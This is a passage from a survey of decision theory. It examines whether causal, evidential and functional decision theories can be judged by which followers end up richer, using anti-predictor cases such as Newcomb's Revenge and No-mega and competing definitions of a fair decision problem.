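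### Which anti-predictors the proof excludes

Lewis's predictor announces his policy before the agent chooses and pays according to the choice she is about to make. He also aims to reward whatever EDT forbids once she has taken the announcement into account. A being could announce a reward for a particular act, such as taking both boxes, but followers of EDT would then perform that act and collect the reward.

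The demon in Newcomb's Revenge responds to what an agent would do in a different problem, so a follower of EDT can find his box empty without contradiction. This holds even if the demon explains everything before she chooses in Revenge, because his explanation can't change what she would do in a problem where she had never heard of him. If someone had warned her in the original problem that she would face both, she would have taken both boxes there, as a follower of FDT would with the same warning.

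No-mega also responds to a choice in another situation. Its rule hurts followers of UDT but not followers of EDT, who refuse to pay Omega anyway. Lewis's reasoning extends to UDT if we move the announcement back into the agent's prior. Suppose she has always known that some being will reward whichever policy UDT rejects, and that the reward is large and likely enough to outweigh everything else. The rejected policy then has the highest expected utility by her prior. UDT would therefore select the policy it rejects, so such a being is impossible. No-mega, however, rewards the fixed policy of refusing to pay Omega. A follower of UDT who knows that No-mega is sufficiently likely will refuse, as in Caspian's case of the numbered box.

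Lewis made an exception that covers both beings. He said that nobody can richly reward what EDT counts as irrational "unless by surprise", and added that two-boxers in Newcomb's problem can't plead surprise, because they knew what to expect. A one-boxer can therefore answer Newcomb's Revenge by saying that anyone may lose to a being she has never heard of, but two-boxers lose to one whose rule they know. This answer is weaker against Schwarz's original question about which disposition to acquire now, because Newcomb's problem would also surprise someone who expects no predictors.

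The proof is also consistent with beings that punish people for the decision theory they endorse. Schwarz, in *Why ain'cha rich?* (2021), a blog post with the same title as Lewis's paper, imagines hosting a dinner for decision theorists. Guests with a record of endorsing CDT choose from a five-star menu, and guests with a record of endorsing EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. He could print this policy on the invitations without contradiction, because a guest's order will not change her record.

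### Poor one-boxers

Schwarz had earlier tried to build a reversed case without surprises, in *Poor one-boxers* (2012). The agent cares only about how much money she can spend today. Each morning she receives a pension, and then a psychologist studies her brain and offers her two boxes. The transparent one holds $10, and the opaque one holds $100 if he has predicted that she will take it alone. He is right about 99% of the time. Her pension is $1,000 if she took both boxes the day before and $100 if she took only one.

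When she chooses, she already has today's pension and doesn't care about tomorrow's, so she faces only a small Newcomb problem. If she follows EDT, she values one box at 0.99 × 100 = $99 and both at 10 + 0.01 × 100 = $11, so she takes one and on most days has $200 to spend. If she follows CDT, she takes both and on most days has $1,010. On average, she has $199 a day under EDT and $1,011 under CDT.

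In this story, two-boxers can taunt one-boxers. Schwarz thinks they would be wrong to, because they take the second box to get $10 today, and the larger pension is a side effect that plays no part in their reasoning. He finds the one-boxers' taunt in Newcomb's problem unfair for a similar reason. He suggests only that the story seems to come close to what Lewis thought impossible.

Lewis's proof doesn't apply to this example because the chooser doesn't care about the reward. A follower of EDT who cared about tomorrow's money as much as today's would compare $1,011 for taking two boxes with $199 for taking one, and would take both. Schwarz also gives a version with infinitely many copies of the agent, in which each copy's choice determines the next copy's pension and no copy cares about any other.

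A supporter of EDT can answer by comparing people who received the same pension. Among those who received $1,000 this morning, one-boxers would average $1,099 and two-boxers $1,011. Among those who received $100, the averages would be $199 and $111. One-boxers do better in each group, and two-boxers are richer overall only because nearly all of them received the larger pension. This is a good answer, but causalists give the same one in Newcomb's problem. They group people by whether the opaque box was full, find two-boxers $1,000 ahead in each group, and conclude that one-boxers are richer overall only because nearly all of them had a full box. The supporter of EDT has to explain why we may group people by their pensions but not by the contents of their boxes. She can say that the agent knows her pension but not what is in the box.

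### Equal opportunity

If two-boxers are poor only because the predictor gave them less to choose from, a fair comparison needs a problem that gives everyone the same chances. Wells illustrates the unfair kind with a case called Bluecomb, where an observer fills the opaque box for people with blue eyes. Blue-eyed Blue takes one box and gets $1 million each month, while green-eyed Green takes both and gets $1,000. Blue is richer, but gives up an extra $1,000 a month by not taking both boxes. Wells thinks the predictor in Newcomb's problem does much the same, but fills the box based on some feature of the brain instead of eye color.

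The philosopher Frank Arntzenius had already proposed a case in which followers of CDT do better, and Schwarz retells it. The Yankees beat the Red Sox 90% of the time. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before the agent bets, a perfect predictor tells her whether her bet will win. If she hears that it will win, she would gain $2 by betting on the Red Sox and $1 by betting on the Yankees. If she hears that it will lose, she would lose $1 on the Red Sox and $2 on the Yankees. A follower of EDT therefore always bets on the Red Sox and loses 70 cents a game on average, while a follower of CDT bets on the Yankees and gains 70 cents. Ahmed and Price reply that the example is subtly incoherent and that Arntzenius averages over the wrong population of bets.

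Wells wanted a case in which nobody could complain about opportunities. In his Newcomb Coin Toss, a fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000. The agent ends up with the box either way, and decides only whether to pay $3,000 for it or take it for free. Paying looks absurd. But a predictor, who arrives after the box is sealed, has forecast whether she will pay and has set a light accordingly:

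- If the box has the cheque and he expects her to take it for free, the light is on.
- If it has the invoice and he expects her to pay, the light is off.
- Otherwise he sets the light by tossing another fair coin.

She may look at the light before deciding, or pay $2,000 to avoid seeing it.

Suppose the predictor is perfect and a follower of EDT sees that the light is on. If she pays for the box, he must have expected it, and the light can then be on only if the box holds the cheque, so she gains $3,000 for certain. If she takes it for free, the chance of a cheque is two thirds and her expected gain is about $2,667, so she prefers to pay. If the light is off, she also pays, because taking the box for free means a certain loss of $4,000, while paying means an expected loss of about $3,667. She knows in advance that she will pay $3,000 whatever she sees, even though paying has no effect on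 what the box contains. She therefore spends $2,000 to avoid seeing the light and then takes the box for free, losing $1,000 a round on average. A follower of CDT takes the box for free whatever the light shows and gains $1,000 a round on average.

Wells concludes that followers of EDT are poorer here because of their decisions, since a coin toss distributed the cheques. He notes that this is compatible with Lewis's proof, because no single choice in the game attracts a rich reward. He rejects the objection that followers of EDT lose only because they can't bind themselves to a plan, since followers of CDT can't bind themselves either and do better anyway.

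In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020), Ahmed defends EDT by arguing that Wells hasn't described a single decision problem in which the claim about wealth is true. One can generate four problems from the example, and followers of EDT do at least as well in each. He also offers a case in which followers of CDT have the same opportunities and end up poorer. Weatherson summarises Ahmed's central complaint as being that the two agents already differ at the first stage, because each knows which theory she will be using at the second. He doubts that a defender of EDT can make this complaint. The agents in Newcomb's problem also have different beliefs, since the two-boxer expects an empty box and the one-boxer a full one. If such a difference makes the comparison unfair, then the original "why ain'cha rich?" taunt was unfair too.

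In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) describe another case, in which John's captors will torture him if a fair coin lands tails. In each of two rounds, he sees a light that is either red or green. It is red with 90% probability if the coin landed tails and 10% if it landed heads. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to make any later light red as well, and his captors erase his memory between rounds. He is sure that he always decides the same way. If he pays, the red light he sees now may be the rigged one, so it is weaker evidence of tails and his probability of torture is lower. EDT therefore recommends paying, while CDT and FDT do not. The captors will torture half the people who pay and half the people who don't, and those who pay will also be poorer. Isaacs and Levinstein admit that the argument fails on one disputed view of how people should update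 when they don't know which round they are in.

Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, also attacks the causalists' claim that two-boxers never had a chance at the million. He adapts a thought experiment about free will. Jones can press button M or button O, and O pays him $1,000. A chip in his brain detects a pattern that always precedes a decision to press M. If the pattern appears, an observer resets the machine so that either button also pays a million. The pattern never appears, and Jones presses O and gets $1,000. Ahmed argues that Jones was free to press M and that the observer had made it impossible to press M without getting the million, so Jones did have an opportunity to get it. The claim about the observer relies on a common judgment about such cases, that someone standing ready to intervene removes an opportunity even if he never acts. A causalist can reject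 that judgment and say that if Jones had pressed M with the machine as it actually was, he would have got nothing.

In the most recent contribution, *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, the statistician Neal (2026) argues that a predictor who relies on statistical patterns could be accurate enough for EDT and CDT to disagree, and that people facing him should take both boxes. Near-perfect prediction, he thinks, would require simulating the agent's thoughts. If such a simulation would be conscious, the agent can't tell whether she is the simulation. The simulation's choice does affect whether the million is there, so CDT recommends taking one box. If Neal is right, followers of CDT get rich when prediction is near-perfect, which is when the taunt is most vivid, and the taunt applies only to predictors of moderate skill.

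### Who faces the same choice

Schwarz traces the whole dispute to a statistical question. Everyone agrees that one should compare people who face the same choice, but there are several ways to decide who those people are. The table shows which group comes out richer under three of these methods in Newcomb's problem, the version with transparent boxes, and the pensioner case from *Poor one-boxers*.

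| People who count as facing the same choice | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Pensioners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those for whom everything outside their control is the same | Two-boxers | Two-boxers | Two-boxers |
| Those with the same information | One-boxers | Two-boxers | One-boxers |
| Everyone in a problem of the same general description | One-boxers | One-boxers | Two-boxers |

Schwarz prefers the first method and Ahmed the second. Defenders of FDT need something like the third, though Schwarz isn't sure how they would apply it in general. The first row matches what CDT recommends in each problem, the second matches EDT, and the third matches FDT, whose followers take both boxes as pensioners because the same function produced yesterday's choice and so today's pension. Picking a row therefore in effect means picking a theory. Schwarz admits he has no independent justification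 for his own row and says nobody else has one either, so arguments from riches "always beg the question".

A more neutral rule would compare people whose circumstances differ only in their choices and whatever their choices make a difference to. Both sides can accept this rule, but they will apply it differently. If making a difference means causing, the rule holds the contents of the opaque box fixed, and two-boxers win. If it means providing evidence, the contents may vary with the choice, and one-boxers win.

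The force of anti-predictor cases also depends on the method of comparison. Ahmed and Price compare the returns to two acts. In Newcomb's Revenge everyone performs the same act, so a defender of EDT can say that there is nothing to compare. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the average wealth of each theory's followers, and by that measure followers of CDT win in Revenge by a million dollars. Yudkowsky and Soares can't easily switch to comparing acts among people with the same information, since that would count against one-boxing with transparent boxes, which FDT recommends.

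### Wealth created and wealth held

Causalists can accept some connection between rationality and riches. In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow looks for one that suits them, using a dialogue between Erica, a one-boxer, and Chloe, a two-boxer. Chloe first proposes that a choice is irrational if the alternative would have earned more in the circumstances the chooser can expect to face. This implies that one-boxing is irrational, but Erica describes a game in which it implies that every choice is irrational. A predictor who is right 80% of the time puts $100 behind whichever of two doors he expects the player not to open. Whichever door the player opens, she wins $20 on average and would have won $80 on average by opening the other.

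Chloe then tries comparing strategies that mix the two options at random, on the assumption that the predictor can't foresee the result. Erica objects that Chloe knows she is predictable, so her success in a world where she isn't has no bearing on what to do in this one. Chloe finally settles on measuring how much each choice squanders. Write R(B | A) for the average return that B would bring in the circumstances an agent can expect if she chooses A. The loss from choosing A over B is then

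R(B | A) − R(A | A)

and a choice is irrational if the alternative has a lower loss. The table gives the figures for Newcomb's problem with a 90% accurate predictor, for the doors, and for a game with two envelopes. Envelope Y always holds $20. Envelope X holds $100 if the predictor, again 90% accurate, expected the player to take Y, and is otherwise empty.

| Choice | Average return | What the alternative would have brought | Loss |
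|---|---|---|---|
| One box | $900,000 | $901,000 | $1,000 |
| Both boxes | $101,000 | $100,000 | −$1,000 |
| Either door | $20 | $80 | $60 |
| Envelope X | $10 | $20 | $10 |
| Envelope Y | $20 | $90 | $70 |

Both doors are now permissible, since neither squanders more than the other. Two-boxing is rational because it adds $1,000 to what the predictor provided. Chloe compares the one-boxer to an heir who inherits a fortune and invests it badly. She judges rationality by the wealth people create, since the wealth they hold may be mostly luck. Erica suggests measuring earnings by how much each player's fortune grew, which would credit her with the million. Chloe replies by imagining that the predictor had paid the million into Erica's bank account the day before. Leaving the $1,000 behind would then add nothing to Erica's fortune, although the game is otherwise the same.

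The envelopes show a drawback of Chloe's measure. She must take X, although people who take X average half as much as people who take Y, and Erica calls this result silly. Erica also wants credit for the million, since her one-boxing is evidence that it was there. Chloe finds this hard to understand, because the predictor had left the money before Erica chose anything. She puts the question off to another day, and they part without agreeing. Chloe's measure credits people only with what their choices cause. This gives a causalist a principled reason to ignore the riches that any predictor hands out, including an anti-predictor, but Erica never accepted that restriction.

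Weatherson compares Gallow's causal theory with EDT in a game where followers of the causal theory end up richer. Only the player sees the result of a fair coin flip. She says "Up" or "Down", and a demon who has accurately predicted her strategy then guesses how the coin landed. If he can learn nothing about the coin from her word, or didn't expect her to say it, he guesses at random.

| Coin | Player's word | Payoff if the demon guesses heads | Payoff if he guesses tails |
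|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads | Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails | Down | 0 | 44 |

On heads, everyone says "Up". On tails, a follower of EDT says "Down", because people who say "Down" get 44 and people who say "Up" average 34. But her answer then lets the demon infer how the coin landed, so she gets 40 on heads and 44 on tails, for an average of 42. A follower of Gallow's theory also says "Up" on tails, because it gets her 12 more than "Down" would have, whereas people who say "Down" get only 4 more than "Up" would have gotten them. Since she says "Up" either way, the demon has to guess at random. All four payoffs for "Up" are then equally likely, and she averages 127.

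Weatherson doesn't take this as support for Gallow's theory, whose followers do worse in Newcomb's problem. He concludes that for almost any two theories, each does better than the other in some problem. The demon in this game only wants to guess the coin correctly, so the game supports his conclusion without a being that punishes people for their theory.

The result also depends on a payoff that is irrelevant to the one decision on which the two players differ. If the payoff of 400 is replaced with x, a player who always says "Up" averages (108 + x)/4, which is less than the other player's 42 when x is below 60. But x matters only on heads, where both players say "Up" for any positive x, and they differ only on tails. Weatherson infers that followers of EDT can't coherently use the "why ain'cha rich?" argument, because it asks which theory one would have been best off adopting at the start,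 while EDT evaluates each choice by what can still follow from it. An agent who selects a policy before the toss, as UDT requires, takes x into account and gets the larger average whether x is above or below 60. Weatherson leaves open whether defenders of theories like FDT may use the argument.

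## Whether anti-predictors can be excluded as unfair

Those who call No-mega and Newcomb's Revenge cheating can argue that a test of decision theories should reward people for deciding well, and that these beings reward something else. Anyone who excludes them for this reason has to say what they reward instead, in a way that doesn't also exclude Newcomb's predictor.

Yudkowsky and Soares start with an agent who always picks the option that comes first in the alphabet. She does badly in most problems, but she gets rich if a reliable predictor rewards exactly the agents who follow this rule and punishes everyone else. Nobody would accept this predictor as a test of decision theories. A causalist can say that Newcomb's predictor favours one-boxers in the same way, so their wealth is no more evidence for FDT than the alphabetiser's wealth is for "alphabetical decision theory".

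They give two answers. First, anyone who explains a theory's success by saying that the problem rewards irrationality needs independent evidence that the theory is irrational. There is plenty of such evidence against the alphabet rule, which gives bad answers nearly everywhere, but whether FDT is irrational is the point in dispute. Second, they think the analogy fails because the alphabet predictor looks at how an agent arrives at her choice, while Newcomb's predictor looks only at what the choice will be. Agents may not choose which procedure they run, but they do choose what to do, and anyone who predictably takes one box gets the million, whatever her reasons. Yudkowsky drew the same distinction earlier in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, where the agent picks the alphabetically last option.

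### Same policy, same payoff

*Fair problem class*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, turns this distinction into a definition. A problem is fair if agents' payoffs depend only on their choices and policies, and not directly on their algorithm. Write π(A) for agent A's policy and U(A) for the payoff she can expect in the problem. The problem is fair if, for any two agents A and B,

π(A) = π(B) implies U(A) = U(B)

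To test a problem for fairness, one checks whether two agents who would act alike in every situation can expect different payoffs.

In the entry's version of the alphabet case, an agent gets $10 if she chooses X over Y because X comes earlier in the alphabet, but nothing if she chooses X because she wants the money. The case fails the fairness test because two agents who always make the same choices can have different reasons, and then only one of them gets paid.

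A law against followers of FDT also fails the test. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, imagines a government that tortures everyone who thinks FDT is the right view. Two people could behave identically all their lives and be treated differently only because of what they privately think about decision theory. In practice, a government would probably have to go by what people say. A law against *saying* that FDT is right would pass the test, because keeping quiet is part of a policy, and a follower of FDT who knew about the law would keep quiet.

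No-mega and the demon in Newcomb's Revenge both count as fair under this definition. Each responds only to what an agent would do in another problem, which the agent's policy already covers, so agents with the same policy always get the same treatment. The definition therefore excludes beings who punish agents for using a particular decision procedure, but not the two cases on which the anti-predictor objection mainly relies.

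Defining fairness by behaviour alone is also easy to get around. Someone who wants to punish followers of FDT can find a problem where they act differently from other people, and base the payoffs on how people act in it. A LessWrong user trying to formalise fairness gave an example with two players. The first cooperates only with blue-eyed people, which is plainly unfair. The second cooperates only with people who would predictably cooperate with the first. The second player responds only to behaviour, but brown-eyed people will still do badly against him, because they have no reason to cooperate with the first player, who never cooperates with them.

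Yudkowsky and Soares use a narrower definition, which they call informal. A problem is fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour "in the dilemma at hand". They discuss a mind reader who gives $1,000,000 to anyone she predicts would two-box in Newcomb's problem, which is in effect Newcomb's Revenge without the boxes. They grant that such beings could make any theory lose, and infer that losing to one is no evidence against a theory. They claim that FDT appears to be superior to CDT and EDT in fair problems, and add that they have been unable to construct an intuitively fair problem in which it loses to a rival.

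Whether No-mega can be excluded as unfair depends on what counts as a single dilemma. In counterfactual mugging, what Omega pays on heads depends on what the agent would do on tails. If each side of the coin is a separate dilemma, counterfactual mugging is unfair, and UDT's supporters lose one of their main examples. If the whole game is one dilemma, then so is the game with Caspian's numbered box, which may contain either No-mega or Omega. No-mega is then part of a fair problem, and the right policy depends on the number on the box.

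### Problems that contain a copy of somebody

FDT can lose even when everything happens within one dilemma. In a case Schwarz calls Procreation, a man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make his life miserable. He also has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. He values existing very highly, even miserably. If FDT recommended against having children, there is a good chance he would never have been born. So if he follows FDT, he has children and is miserable, whereas if he follows CDT, he reasons that he already exists, has no children, and lives much better.

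The Procreation dilemma passes the formal test for fairness, because the father is part of the environment and is the same for every son, and how the son's life goes depends only on whether he has children.

One of two objections that defenders of FDT have raised to the case is that it leads to a regress, as a commenter on Schwarz's post pointed out. The father had children for the same reason as the son, so he must have believed the same thing about his own father, and so on back. The first man in the line without such a father would have stayed childless, and the line would have ended with him. Schwarz answered that he never meant the links to be certain, so nothing in his examples is impossible. That doesn't fully remove the regress, but a son who merely believes he has such ancestors has the same reason to act.

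Another defender complained that the case punishes followers of FDT in particular, and rewrote it so that the father follows whatever theory the son follows. A follower of CDT would then probably never have been born, because his father would also have followed CDT and stayed childless. A follower of FDT exists and is miserable, which he prefers to not existing, so the ranking of the two theories is reversed. This may be the better comparison, but it needs a justification, because a man who follows CDT can have a father who followed FDT.

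Yudkowsky and Soares describe the same difficulty in a footnote. Suppose someone keeps a copy of Fiona, an FDT agent, and punishes anyone who does what the copy does. Fiona always loses this game, while CDT and EDT agents might win. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the game unfair to her. They suggest comparing her result with that of Carl, a CDT agent, in a game built around a copy of Carl, but admit that they don't know a principled, general way to convert a game about one agent into a game about another.

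In 2012, a LessWrong user had already deliberately built problems like this for timeless decision theory (TDT), Yudkowsky's forerunner of FDT. In one, Omega announces that it has simulated a TDT agent facing the same problem, and that it put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if the simulated agent took one box. A TDT agent knows that the simulation will do whatever she does, so she takes one box and gets $1,000,000. Anyone else can work out that the simulation took one box, take both, and get $1,001,000. The transparent box can hold as much as $1,000,000, and at that amount the others get twice as much as she does.

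In his other problem, the agent may take only one of ten boxes. Omega has put $1,000,000 in the box that a simulated TDT agent was least likely to choose, or the lowest-numbered such box if there was a tie. A TDT agent can do no better than choose at random, which wins 10% of the time. Agents that follow other theories work this out, take box 1, and win. One reader pointed out that a similar problem can be built against any theory and concluded that no theory can be best. Another thought this conclusion premature, since somebody might still define a class of fair problems that excludes this one.

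Simulating followers of both theories doesn't settle whether the problem is fair either. In a later variant, Omega tosses a coin to decide whether to simulate a CDT agent or a TDT agent, and fills the opaque box if the simulated agent takes only one box. With the usual prizes, a TDT agent takes one box and averages $500,000, while a CDT agent takes both and averages $501,000. If the TDT agent took both boxes, so would her simulated counterpart, and she would get only $1,000. The box is full half the time only because TDT agents take one box, and this benefits all players, including those who take both.

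Everyone in these problems knows the rules, and the payoffs depend only on what people do. So when Yudkowsky and Soares report finding no "intuitively fair" problem in which FDT loses, their claim depends heavily on what "intuitively" means.

### Knowing which problem one is in

No-mega and the demon in Revenge rely on surprise, so a definition posted on LessWrong in 2013 excludes them. Under this definition, the agent must know, as background knowledge, which thought experiment she is in. Predictors may ask only what she would do in situations that belong to that thought experiment and in which she still has that knowledge.

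Newcomb's problem counts as fair under this definition, whether the boxes are opaque or transparent, and so does Parfit's hitchhiker, the case of the driver in the desert. Revenge fails because the demon asks what the agent would do if she thought she was in Newcomb's problem. No-mega fails because it asks what she would do if she had never met it. The game with the numbered box is fair as long as No-mega asks what she would do on seeing Omega come out of that same box, but it doesn't count against UDT, because an agent who follows UDT can read the number and choose her policy to suit it. The person who posted the definition wrote that it is easy to show Newcomb's problem is fair by this standard, and that the real argument would be about why to use it instead of one that favours CDT or EDT.

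*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, which answers Bentham's Bulldog, sets out a similar standard as four conditions:

1. The agent gets to make decisions.
2. Predictors such as Omega can simulate her perfectly.
3. She knows everything about the set-up beforehand, including which simulations of her there might be.
4. Predictors can simulate her actions but have no information about her decision theory.

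If two situations look identical to her, such as a simulation and reality, the third condition requires only that she have well-calibrated probabilities for which one she is in.

The post then applies these conditions to Newcomb's Revenge. The demon learns what the agent would do in Newcomb's problem by simulating her in it, so the agent makes two choices, one in the simulation and one in reality. The two situations look different, so she can choose differently in each. The table shows what the real agent receives.

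| | Real agent takes one box | Real agent takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated agent takes one box | $0 | $1,000 |
| Simulated agent takes both boxes | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |

A follower of FDT who knows all this takes both boxes in the simulation and in reality, as a follower of CDT does. She loses only if the simulated agent thinks that her own problem is real, which breaks the third condition. So on this account, she loses in Revenge only through deception.

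The post argues against letting predictors deceive people because deception can make any theory win. In the comments, its author gives a simple example. An agent is told that option A pays $10 and option B pays nothing, when the reverse is true. Followers of CDT, EDT and FDT all choose A and get nothing. "Bad Decision Theory", which always does the opposite of what CDT recommends, gets the $10, but nobody would count this in its favour.

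The example is convincing about lies, but the demon in Revenge doesn't need to lie. Schwarz says only that the demon has tried to detect what the agent would do in Newcomb's problem. The demon could do this without simulating and deceiving an agent, by reading the agent's letters or talking to her friends. The agent's own beliefs could all be true, and the demon has correctly found that she would take one box if she met Newcomb's predictor. Excluding this demon requires a rule about which hypothetical questions a predictor may ask. The 2013 definition supplies such a rule, but an objection to deception no longer explains why anyone should accept it.

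Readers of *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* raised a different objection. If the simulated agent knows that the real problem is Revenge, she can tell that she is a simulation when she is offered Newcomb's problem. Her answer is then a poor guide to what she would do in a real Newcomb's problem, which is what the demon wanted to know. The author replied that simulated agents learn only that they *might* be simulations, and gave an example in which both problems could be real. In "Mini Newcomb" the prizes are $1 and $1,000. In "Bloody Revenge" they are $1 million and $1 billion, and the billion goes to people who would take both boxes in Mini Newcomb. A follower of FDT who thinks either problem may be real will take both boxes in Mini Newcomb, because the billion matters far more to her than the thousand.

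Suppose q is Bloody Revenge's share of the joint weight. One-boxing in Mini Newcomb gains $999 with weight 1 − q and loses $1 billion with weight q, so it is the better policy only if q is below about one in a million. The author concludes that Mini Newcomb cannot be treated as an isolated problem to which a theory gives "an answer". The only remedy is to specify the possible problems and their weights as inputs to the theory. People who raise the anti-predictor objection ask for something very close to this. The third condition guarantees that a follower of FDT will respond well to the weights, but it assumes that she already has accurate ones. One reader doubted that an AI exposed to such predictors could safely assume its weights were accurate.

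The four conditions may also unintentionally help CDT, because they allow Neal's argument that someone who may be the simulation should take one box even by CDT's standards. Suppose that a follower of CDT thinks she has an even chance of being the simulation and cares about how much the real agent gets. One-boxing then gains $1,000,000 if she is the simulation and loses $1,000 if she isn't, an average gain of $499,500, so she takes one box. A commenter argued on these grounds that CDT and FDT must agree under the four conditions, but they can differ if a follower of CDT cares only about her own money or is sure that she is real. Still, a class of problems that protects FDT from Revenge by including simulations may also remove much of FDT's advantage in Newcomb's problem.

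### Whether Newcomb's problem is itself fair

Schwarz doesn't see why anyone should consider Revenge more unfair than the original. Each demon in effect gives $1,000,000 to anyone she believes has a certain disposition, and he finds the cases "completely analogous".

In Newcomb's problem, unlike in Revenge, someone who learns the rule while standing in front of the boxes can act on it by taking one box, and people who do this nearly always find the million. Yudkowsky's *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* makes it a principle of rationality that one should never end up envying "someone else's mere choices". A two-boxer in Newcomb's problem envies the one-boxer's choice and could have made it too. In Revenge, the poorer agent has made the same choice as the richer one, and can envy only what the other would have done elsewhere.

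The phrase "in the dilemma at hand" picks out the problems where a choice can respond to the rule, so it isn't an arbitrary addition. But Schwarz was asking which disposition to acquire before meeting either demon. For that question the distinction doesn't matter, because people can still become one-boxers or two-boxers, and each demon will pay them accordingly.

Causalists go further and deny that Newcomb's problem is fair. In his referee's report on the FDT paper, Schwarz asks what it means for an outcome to depend only on the agent's behaviour in the dilemma at hand. If the dependence is evidential, EDT will often do better than FDT. If it isn't, causalists will say that the outcome in Newcomb's problem also depends on what is in the opaque box, which is entirely outside the agent's control. Schwarz can vaguely see a reading on which FDT does best in many fair problems, but he calls it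 peculiar and tailored to FDT. A commenter on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* argues that usefulness is a causal notion, so Newcomb's predictor punishes people for picking the most useful option. Bentham's Bulldog holds that Newcomb's problem is unfair in the same way as Revenge, because the money in the box depends on people's judgments in a decision problem.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor "doesn't punish rational agents; she punishes two-boxers". A small change to the problem supports them. Suppose the transparent box holds a $1,000 bill that whoever takes the box must pay. A follower of CDT leaves that box behind, and the predictor foresees this, so the agent gets the million. The predictor's rule hasn't changed, so it evidently depends on whether agents take two boxes, not on whether they do what is causally most useful. This answers the commenter but not Schwarz, who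 can say that a fair test puts the same boxes in front of everyone, and that Newcomb's predictor gives one-boxers a full opaque box and two-boxers an empty one.

His complaint suggests an alternative definition, under which a problem is fair only if everything outside the agent's control is the same no matter who is choosing. The table applies this definition and two of the earlier ones to the cases discussed so far.

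| Case | Same policy, same payoff | Agent knows which problem she is in (2013) | Same circumstances for everyone | Who does better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Fair | Fair | Unfair | FDT |
| Alphabet case | Unfair | Unfair | Unfair | The alphabet rule |
| Law against believing in FDT | Unfair | Unfair | Unfair | CDT |
| No-mega | Fair | Unfair | Unfair | CDT |
| Newcomb's Revenge | Fair | Unfair | Unfair | CDT |
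| Procreation | Fair | Fair | Fair | CDT |
| Boxes filled by simulating a TDT agent | Fair | Fair | Fair | CDT |

CDT wins every case in the table that is fair by the causalist's definition. The 2013 definition counts Newcomb's problem as fair and Revenge as unfair, which suits FDT, but it also counts two cases that FDT loses as fair. Excluding those two would require another clause about copies and relatives, and nobody has stated one that works in general.

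The formal definition, strictly applied, may even exclude most realistic predictors. *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a Fair Problem?* describes a predictor who can reliably predict only agents with simple enough algorithms. Two agents with the same policy, one simple and one complicated, may get different payoffs because the predictor misjudges the complicated one. One reply is that if the game were repeated many times, the predictor could learn from each agent's conduct, and eventually only the policy would matter. But people usually have to judge one another's character after a short acquaintance, and they read open people better than guarded ones. Newcomb's predictor can be wrong 1% of the time and still be fair, provided her mistakes don't depend on how the agent thinks.

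### A class without a definition

MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, objects to the appeal to fairness as a whole. He argues that if FDT's defenders can't define the class of fair problems or explain why it is interesting, FDT's success within it is weak evidence for the theory. He thinks that a definition wouldn't be enough, because decision theories disagree about how to calculate expected utility. Causalists hold that two-boxing has the higher expected utility in Newcomb's problem, and evidentialists hold the same of abstaining from smoking in the smoking lesion problem, so claiming that FDT gets the most utility in the classic cases assumes FDT's way of calculating it. He also points out that which theory someone would want their daughter to follow depends on the world she lives in. If people there burned followers of FDT at the stake, he would hope that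 she followed any other theory.

Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, conceded part of this in the comments, agreeing that the FDT paper should have given at least a simple setting in which fairness is rigorously defined. He proposed a one-player game drawn as a tree. Chance decides what happens at some branching points, and the player decides at others. Points that look the same to her form a group, and her policy must prescribe the same act at every point in the group. Each path through the tree ends in a payoff.

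Such a tree can't represent the alphabet case, because it can't record *why* the player acted. It can represent Newcomb's problem if the predictor's simulation is one of the points where the player chooses. It can also represent Newcomb's Revenge, where the tree contains the two choices that *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* describes, so the best policy is to take both boxes at each. If chance decides at the start whether the player will face Newcomb's problem or Revenge, she can't tell a real Newcomb's problem from the demon's simulation of one, so she must make the same choice in both. Her best policy then depends on the probability at the first branching point, with the threshold just below one half, as before.

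Demski also stated a principle that such trees obey. Anyone who poses a decision problem should have in mind a well-specified way of putting agents into it, which he calls the problem's construction, and the fair way to judge agents is by how well they deal with the construction. In this setting, "UDT gets the most utility" means that UDT gets the highest expected value by its own prior. Demski considers this claim well defined and thinks it may answer MacAskill. In reply to the charge of begging the question, he argued that CDT and EDT aren't in the same position as FDT. In many of the paper's problems, followers of CDT and EDT who could choose a procedure for later use would, by their own standards, choose FDT over their own theory, while a follower of FDT would stay with FDT.

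This is a better defence than the original appeal to fairness. It defines the class and gives a reason to be interested in it, and no theory can beat UDT there as long as the probabilities in the tree are correct. But the person who draws the tree has to supply those probabilities, and a tree that contains only Newcomb's predictor gives Revenge a weight of zero. Calling Revenge unfair doesn't help someone who expects their machine to face it, and a reader of the 2012 post had already suggested that separating fair problems from unfair ones matters less than finding out which problems we, or the agents we build, will actually face.

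## How to score a decision theory over many problems

Claiming that one decision theory does better than another requires a rule for combining results from different problems. Authors often skip this step, as Sjölander (2026) complains in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*. MacAskill makes the complaint in more detail in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, collecting passages in which Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) measure FDT by how much its followers get, the average from repeating one dilemma, results in fair problems only, and utility in worlds the agent isn't in. These measures can rank the same two theories differently.

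### One problem, or every problem in a class

U(T, i) is the average utility that followers of theory T get in problem i. The simplest standard ranks T above T′ if U(T, i) is greater than U(T′, i) for a single chosen problem i. Using this standard means assuming that no other problem matters. An anti-predictor belongs to some other problem, so it can't change the ranking, and the ranking doesn't show how T's followers would fare if they met one.

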